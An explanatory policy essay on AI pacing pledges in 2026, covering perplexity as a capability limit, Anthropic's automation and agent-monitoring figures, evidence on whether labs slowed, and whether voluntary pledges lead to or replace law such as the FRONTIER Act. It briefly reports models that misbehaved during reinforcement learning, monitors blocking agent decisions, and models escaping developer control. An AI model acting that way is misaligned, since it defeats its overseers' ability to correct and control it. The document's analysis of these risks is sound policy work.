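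OpenAI has not specified the milestone, how it would be measured or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). InfoCom adds that the November 30 post left open how to enforce the limits and what role governments might play. A perplexity score also does not measure how far a model exceeds people, so someone would still have to compare the model with human experts on actual tasks.

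### Can rivals use the same yardstick?

Perplexity depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose one model treats "unhappy" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, while another splits it into "un" and "happy" and gives each part a probability of 1/4. Both models give the whole word the same probability, since 1/4 × 1/4 is 1/16, but the first has a perplexity of 16 on this word and the second has a perplexity of 4. For this reason, Lambert warns against comparing models with different vocabularies in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*.

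Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's test text, with permission, and a model, MAI-2 Base, that divides text in the same way as OpenAI's models. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Microsoft published the kind of information needed for a shared limit, although it had not signed the White House accord.

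To compare models from companies that divide text into tokens differently, Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested measuring "bits per byte", which divides a model's total uncertainty by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. In the example, both models need four bits to identify a seven-letter word, so they get the same score. Companies would also need a common test text that none of them had used in training. OpenAI calculates its scores with its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, as InfoCom notes, but an embedded evaluator could.

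A more basic objection is that perplexity measures only pre-training. Thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In that time the company made its models much more capable, mostly through post-training and a shift to step-by-step reasoning. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have permitted nearly all of that progress. Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with other measurements. He acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from reasoning, but argues that pre-training creates the abilities that later training draws out.

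### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In it, co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate on measurement, but argued against relying on perplexity. He said that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

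OpenAI's own history supports the objection about missing capabilities. The objection about gaming is also persuasive. Companies normally want their models to score well on tests, but a company close to a perplexity limit would want its model to look worse at prediction than it was. It could, for instance, leave out training material that resembled the test.

Kaplan's concern about reinforcement learning is even more serious. A company that could not improve pre-training would have a reason to spend more on the trial-and-reward methods that the limit did not cover. OpenAI had paused that kind of training in August because its models had misbehaved. A workable agreement would therefore need to measure the finished model as well as the base model, which would take more testing and leave more room for disagreement.

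Kaplan's objections are reasons not to use perplexity as the only limit, but a flawed measure can still be useful for disclosure. If a company's scores improve twice as fast as they did the year before, outsiders learn that something has changed, even if they cannot compare the company with its rivals. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track" and hoped that other companies would publish theirs.

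Anthropic had suggested three other measurements in September, covering the automation of AI research, the supervision of AI agents and the use of computing power. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives the company's first results. Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work and took part in more than 90% of it. Monitors blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion decisions by AI agents, or one in every 47,000. In one week in July, safety work took up 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development.

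A limit on automation would address recursive self-improvement more directly than a limit on perplexity would. But someone has to decide when Claude is "leading" work rather than helping with it, and a company near the limit could define "leading" more narrowly. The share of computing power spent on safety research is easier to measure, though a company could raise it by relabelling ordinary research as safety research.

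### Has any company measurably slowed down?

The companies have delivered some of what they promised. Outsiders have entered Anthropic and OpenAI, and three companies have published figures on pre-training that they used to keep secret. OpenAI has given outsiders only part of the access Altman pledged, and the proposed limits have not been adopted.

Besides its two pauses, OpenAI stopped 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint so that the engineers could work on securing its systems. Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Despite these delays, the available measurements show AI progress speeding up.

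METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

Anthropic's delay is small by comparison. If the company made no progress for six weeks and then advanced at twice the old rate for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still make as much progress as it once made in 92 weeks. At the lowest rate in METR's range, it would make about 60 weeks' worth. These figures exaggerate the effect of the delay, because Anthropic postponed only pre-training and could keep improving its existing models.

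METR's estimate covers the period before the delay began, so it cannot show whether the delay worked. It does imply that Anthropic, working at twice its earlier speed, would have to stop for half of every year to return to its earlier pace.

In November, Anthropic concluded that it had crossed its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The policy it adopted in February does not require it to slow down after crossing that threshold. The company also cautioned investors in its filing to go public that Amodei's call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

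OpenAI's perplexity scores also improved much faster in 2026 than before. The company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Both companies kept releasing advanced models after their leaders called for a slowdown, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, which cites The Washington Post.

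The pledges may still have had an effect. A company that is pacing itself can go faster than it did last year, as long as it goes more slowly than it could. But outsiders can't see how fast it could have gone, so it can always say that it is pacing itself. The scores that OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have published at least give outsiders a baseline. If the next models improve on those scores more slowly than the 2026 models improved on their predecessors, the companies will have some evidence of restraint. Evaluators with access to the training plans could then check whether the companies chose to slow down or ran into technical trouble.

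## Do voluntary pledges lead to law or take its place?

No federal law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to admit outside evaluators or to publish the figures they now release. Some people who follow the industry predict codification, in which companies try a practice, it becomes standard, and legislators make it compulsory. Others predict displacement, in which a pledge persuades voters and officials that someone is already dealing with the problem, and the pressure for a law fades. Both can happen at once. For example, a pledge to publish test results might make a disclosure law easier to pass but a stricter law harder to pass.

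### From company policy to statute

Published safety frameworks are the clearest case of a voluntary practice becoming law. Anthropic released the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to write their own. The EU included frameworks in its code of practice in July 2025, and California made them a legal duty in September 2025. New York and Illinois then copied California. Because the major developers already published frameworks, they could hardly argue that the duty was impossible to meet.

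Anthropic had hoped for something like this, and Amodei counts all three state laws among the ones the company backed.

California State Senator Scott Wiener tried to make safety frameworks compulsory before they were common. When he introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only leading developers that had published one. The bill would have required a written safety protocol, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but the governor vetoed it. Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law a year after the veto. The spread of frameworks in the meantime may have helped, but SB 53 also required much less, so it would probably have been easier to pass anyway.

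Legislators also copied only the part of the practice that companies found easy to follow. They left out the promise to pause, which Anthropic withdrew before any legislature required one.

Once a practice becomes law, a company may keep two versions of it, as Anthropic does with its separate compliance framework. thezvi worries that companies will submit one document to satisfy the law and keep another "for real". Companies have an understandable reason to do this, since they can be fined for breaking a commitment in the legal document.

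Governments can also revoke binding rules that follow voluntary pledges. In October 2023, three months after the first White House commitments, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. Congress has not passed a law to replace the commitments, more than three years after the companies made them.

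### Do pledges weaken support for regulation?

The best-known evidence that voluntary pledges can take the place of law comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials to test whether companies can use modest self-regulation to head off stricter laws. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much tougher government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

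Activists campaign for bills and officials write them, so their responses to a pledge matter a great deal. If a modest pledge satisfies them, voters may never hear about a strict bill.

Later experiments on the public found much less displacement. In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) ran two randomised experiments with more than 2,800 participants, chosen to resemble the US population. They used real companies' pledges and the kinds of law that legislators were debating.

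Kim and colleagues ran an experiment in which some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste and others did not. They also varied whether participants learned that the company supported or opposed a bottle deposit law. The pledges made Coca-Cola seem more moral and credible, but had no statistically significant effect on support for the law. Nor did the pledges make the company noticeably better at persuading people to support or oppose it.

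The other experiment concerned neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on that subject. To make opinions as easy to change as possible, Kim and colleagues chose an issue few people knew about, added an environmental group's endorsement of Walmart's efforts, and gave everyone arguments against regulation. Support for regulation still rose slightly after people read about Walmart, by about 3 points out of 100 (a seventh of a standard deviation) in a comparison between groups and by about 5 points when the same people answered twice.

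Reading about Walmart's efforts seems to have affected support for regulation in two opposing ways. People who read about them thought the company was less likely to oppose regulation, and people who thought so tended to support regulation more. But the readers also thought the problem was already being fixed, and people who believed that tended to support regulation less. When Kim and colleagues repeated the original test of an industry-wide programme, they found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check on whether they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points.

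Given these results, one company's pledge is unlikely to greatly reduce public support for AI regulation. The results are less reassuring about officials and activists, whom Kim and colleagues did not test, or about what happens when a company with a good reputation lobbies a legislator directly. The White House accord is also closer to an industry-wide programme than to Coca-Cola's pledge, because six companies signed it together.

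*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of people in seven countries. On average, respondents preferred government authority to private authority, though Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. People who trusted technology firms were not significantly more or less supportive of regulation than people who didn't. A pledge that makes a company seem trustworthy may therefore do little to reduce demand for a law, although a survey can't show what would happen if people's trust changed.

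A pledge can displace law even if voters don't change their minds. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by the economists Egorov and Harstad, models companies that face both boycotts and regulators. In this model, self-regulation saves the government some administrative costs but causes delays. Companies restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott when no regulator is active, and activists benefit. If a regulator is active, companies do so to forestall regulation, which benefits them at the activists' expense. If the model is right, a pledge that was a clear gain for campaigners in 2023, when Congress was doing little, could be a way for companies to avoid stricter regulation in 2027.

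A government can also choose to let voluntary standards take the place of law. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) asked Congress to rely on existing regulators and "industry-led standards" rather than create a new federal body to write AI rules. It also asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. If Congress did both, the companies' own standards would replace state safety laws, and no federal safety agency would take over.

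### What companies do when legislators propose a law

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should make the rules for frontier models. OpenAI had already published the kind of safety protocol the bill would have required, so it was partly opposing a requirement to do what it already did. It had more reason to object to the requirements that went further. Elon Musk supported the bill, though it would have covered his own company, xAI.

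In July 2024, Anthropic urged legislators to amend SB 1047 to let each company decide what its protocol contained and to greatly narrow the state's power to act before any harm had happened. Legislators made some of these changes. Amodei then told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain of this. SB 53 later followed much the same design Anthropic had requested.

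Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. The month before, OpenAI had written to Governor Gavin Newsom asking that California treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Both were voluntary, so a pledge would have replaced a legal duty. OpenAI said it made the request because rules should be consistent across the country. Companies do have an interest in consistency, since three states already set different deadlines or conditions for similar duties, but a binding federal law could also provide it.

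The two companies also differed on preemption of state laws. In March 2025, OpenAI suggested to the White House that AI companies enter a voluntary partnership with the federal government and get relief from state laws. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress considered that year, because it would have blocked state laws without replacing them with a federal one. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

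Anthropic's record in Congress is hard to reconcile with the essays of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says that Anthropic has used its influence to support only one federal bill, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The bill, an industry draft from October 2026, would have overridden certain state AI laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. A month later, Amodei asked for nearly the opposite on both points. Bullock expects Anthropic to keep opposing strong legislation whatever its staff write.

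His prediction seems too sweeping at the state level, where Anthropic supported three laws that passed. But those laws mostly require disclosure and audits, and Anthropic was already publishing frameworks and risk reports. It has shown that it will support laws close to its own practice, but has not yet shown that it will lobby for a law that could stop one of its training runs.

### Money in the 2026 elections

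Two networks of political committees spent similar amounts on the midterms. Public First, which favours stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million, and Leading the Future, which favours light federal rules, spent at least $54 million (NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, 2026). Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First's political arm in February 2026. Leading the Future's largest named donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who together gave $25 million (HR NEWS, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025.

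The campaign for stricter rules also depended on a frontier developer's money. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, a central dispute between the groups was whether a single national system should override state laws.

Their most expensive contest was a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York, where one candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written the RAISE Act. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost. Other legislators may have taken his defeat as a warning that they could lose an election over an AI bill, though Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to the issue.

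Leading the Future became more cautious after the primaries. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites an analysis of campaign finance records in Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), which found that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleged that this broke disclosure rules.

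Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit reported. Public First backed 17, and 10 won. These win rates don't fairly measure influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats. Public First's winners include Wiener, who wrote both California bills, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

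### The charge of regulatory capture

Each side accuses the other of regulatory capture. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that Amodei's plan would hand control of AI development to evaluators and safety groups with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. It goes too far when it describes all of these institutions as directly controlled by Anthropic and people close to it. METR, for instance, publicly estimated that the speed of Anthropic's progress had about doubled, an awkward finding for a company calling for a slowdown.

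The narrower worry about conflicts of interest is reasonable. Few organisations can test a frontier model, many of their staff know people at the companies, and compulsory testing would bring them a lot of work. Legislators can reduce these conflicts by banning financial ties between auditors and developers, as Illinois has done, and by having a public agency license the testers.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project have a different concern. They wrote in a November essay that under Amodei's proposal companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reports. This could happen without anyone bribing or befriending a regulator if the tests cannot detect the danger.

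A company may be right to support or oppose a rule even if it benefits from doing so. A more useful question is how much the rule would restrict the company proposing it. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. That is at least four times Anthropic's current wait, so the law would slow Anthropic as well as its rivals.

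### What the current proposals would require

| Proposal | Main duties | When the government could intervene | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's June proposal | Outside testing for four dangers; strong security; prompt incident reports | It could block the release of a model with unacceptable risks | Company proposal |
| Amodei's November principles | Risk assessments before training or internal use; testing; embedded evaluators; a wait before new models help build their successors; safety thresholds | It could block training, internal use or release | Outline for legislation |
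| FRONTIER Act | Frameworks that meet federal minimum standards; yearly audits; continuous outside assessment of the largest developers | It could suspend development or use if a catastrophic risk was imminent | In House committees since July 23 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No superintelligence; a pause in advanced AI development until federal rules exist | The ban would apply without a finding about a particular model | Introduced in September |

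In June, Amodei proposed testing by either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. He wanted the power to block a model limited to the four named dangers, with safeguards against political favouritism. In November he proposed extending government control to earlier stages, because a model can escape or be stolen while only the company's staff are using it.

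In September he had considered setting the pace either by limiting the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities or by blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety measures. He now prefers thresholds, because they let a company advance further by making its models safer. Parekh observes that the plan comes close to a licence to train.

The proposed wait would apply to using a new model to improve its successors. Researchers could presumably keep using the previous model in the meantime, so progress would slow but not stop. Common Dreams reported that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration.

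The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the four proposals. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it with four co-sponsors, two from each party, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels of duty:

- Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.
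- A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also publish and follow a framework and pay for a yearly audit.
- A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to assess its precautions continuously.

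Unlike the state laws, the bill would let a federal official set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would make it harder for a company to protect itself by promising little. Most fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. Suppose the developer with $20 billion in revenue skipped its promised outside test and kept the model on sale for 100 days. If the violation lasted all 100 days, the fine could reach $100 million, or 0.5% of revenue, compared with $1 million in California.

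The verifiers would judge whether precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard is open to abuse because a developer that expected its model to cure several diseases could use those benefits to justify a considerable chance of disaster, which the people exposed to it might not accept.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend its development or use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. This change would be important because a model might be out of its developer's control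 by the time anyone could call the danger imminent.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how people use AI.

The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft from the same two sponsors, would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. If Congress turned today's practices into national law and barred the states from going further, the law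 would therefore displace stricter state rules as well as set a national minimum.

Amodei wants a federal law mainly to set a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law, according to thezvi.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. Reason magazine reported in November that the bill would also ban systems with listed "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Sanders argues that someone racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the accelerator. The ban's main advantage is that it would not depend on accurate measurements of how dangerous a model is. But officials would still have to decide which models count as precursors,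 and a broad definition could cover AI that people already use.

### How the new Congress changes the odds

Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the ban will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses. Senator Maria Cantwell, who could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, published a plan in October for federal safety standards, continuous testing and audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Some Republicans also want legislation. In September, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

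Trump can veto any of these bills, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. The White House framework suggests that he most wants an AI law to preempt state laws, so Democrats may have to decide how much state power to give up in return for binding federal rules. That makes a revised FRONTIER Act more likely to pass than Amodei's full list, and the ban least likely. Casar seems to recognise the difficulty, since Reason reports that he has named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the new Congress.

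### Should advocates ask companies or governments?

Someone who wants to influence a training run that starts next month has to ask the company. OpenAI stopped its most capable training within days of a failure in September, while Congress has debated frontier AI for years without passing a law. A company that tries a precaution also shows legislators that the precaution is possible. The main risk is that campaigners spend their time winning a promise instead of campaigning for a law, and the company then changes its mind, as Anthropic did about pausing.

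Asking governments for a law is the only way to reach companies that don't want to cooperate. A law can also protect a careful developer from losing business to a careless rival, and spare both from making an agreement that might violate competition law. But advocates may wait years and get nothing. They may also get a weak federal law that overrides stronger state ones, so campaigners who ask only for "regulation" may help pass a bill they would have opposed.

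Many groups ask for both voluntary pledges and laws. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations called the companies' voluntary transparency "a step forward", then asked for mandatory standards, compulsory independent audits and no weakening of strong state laws. The prospect of a law gives companies a reason to make pledges, which legislators can then copy.

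Asking for both a pledge and a law can fail if companies pledge mainly to avoid the law. The developer in the earlier example would gain $10 million from praise and avoid $80 million in losses by agreeing to outside testing that costs $70 million. If $50 million of those losses would come from a strict law it hopes to prevent, and campaigners will pursue that law anyway, agreeing is worth only $40 million and the company refuses. But if it expects a law to require the same testing next year, it will have to pay most of the $70 million regardless. Starting early might then cost only $20 million, so it agrees. Asking for both therefore works best when the pledge and the law require the same thing and the law looks likely to pass.

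Advocates also disagree about whether to praise companies for pledges. Opponents worry that praise will make the public think the problem is solved. People in the Walmart experiment did shift toward that view, though their support for regulation did not fall. Public criticism can counter this impression. In an experiment with 2,112 Swiss voters, Kolcava found that accusing companies of exaggerating their environmental efforts made people see self-regulation as less effective.

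If critics are just as harsh on a company whether or not it lets in outside evaluators, it has one less reason to let them in, and Amodei's race to the top becomes harder to start.

An advocate can avoid much of this problem by giving credit for specific actions and explaining what they leave out. For example, an advocate could accurately say that OpenAI has admitted four outside assessors, but that none of them is responsible for checking whether it follows its own safety rules. It would be less accurate to say that the company has agreed to independent oversight or that it has done nothing.

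Amodei himself writes, in a passage thezvi quotes, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". To test how far Anthropic will act on that view, Bullock proposes that someone write the strong federal bill Amodei's essay describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports it. Bullock has promised to think better of the company if it puts significant resources behind such a bill.
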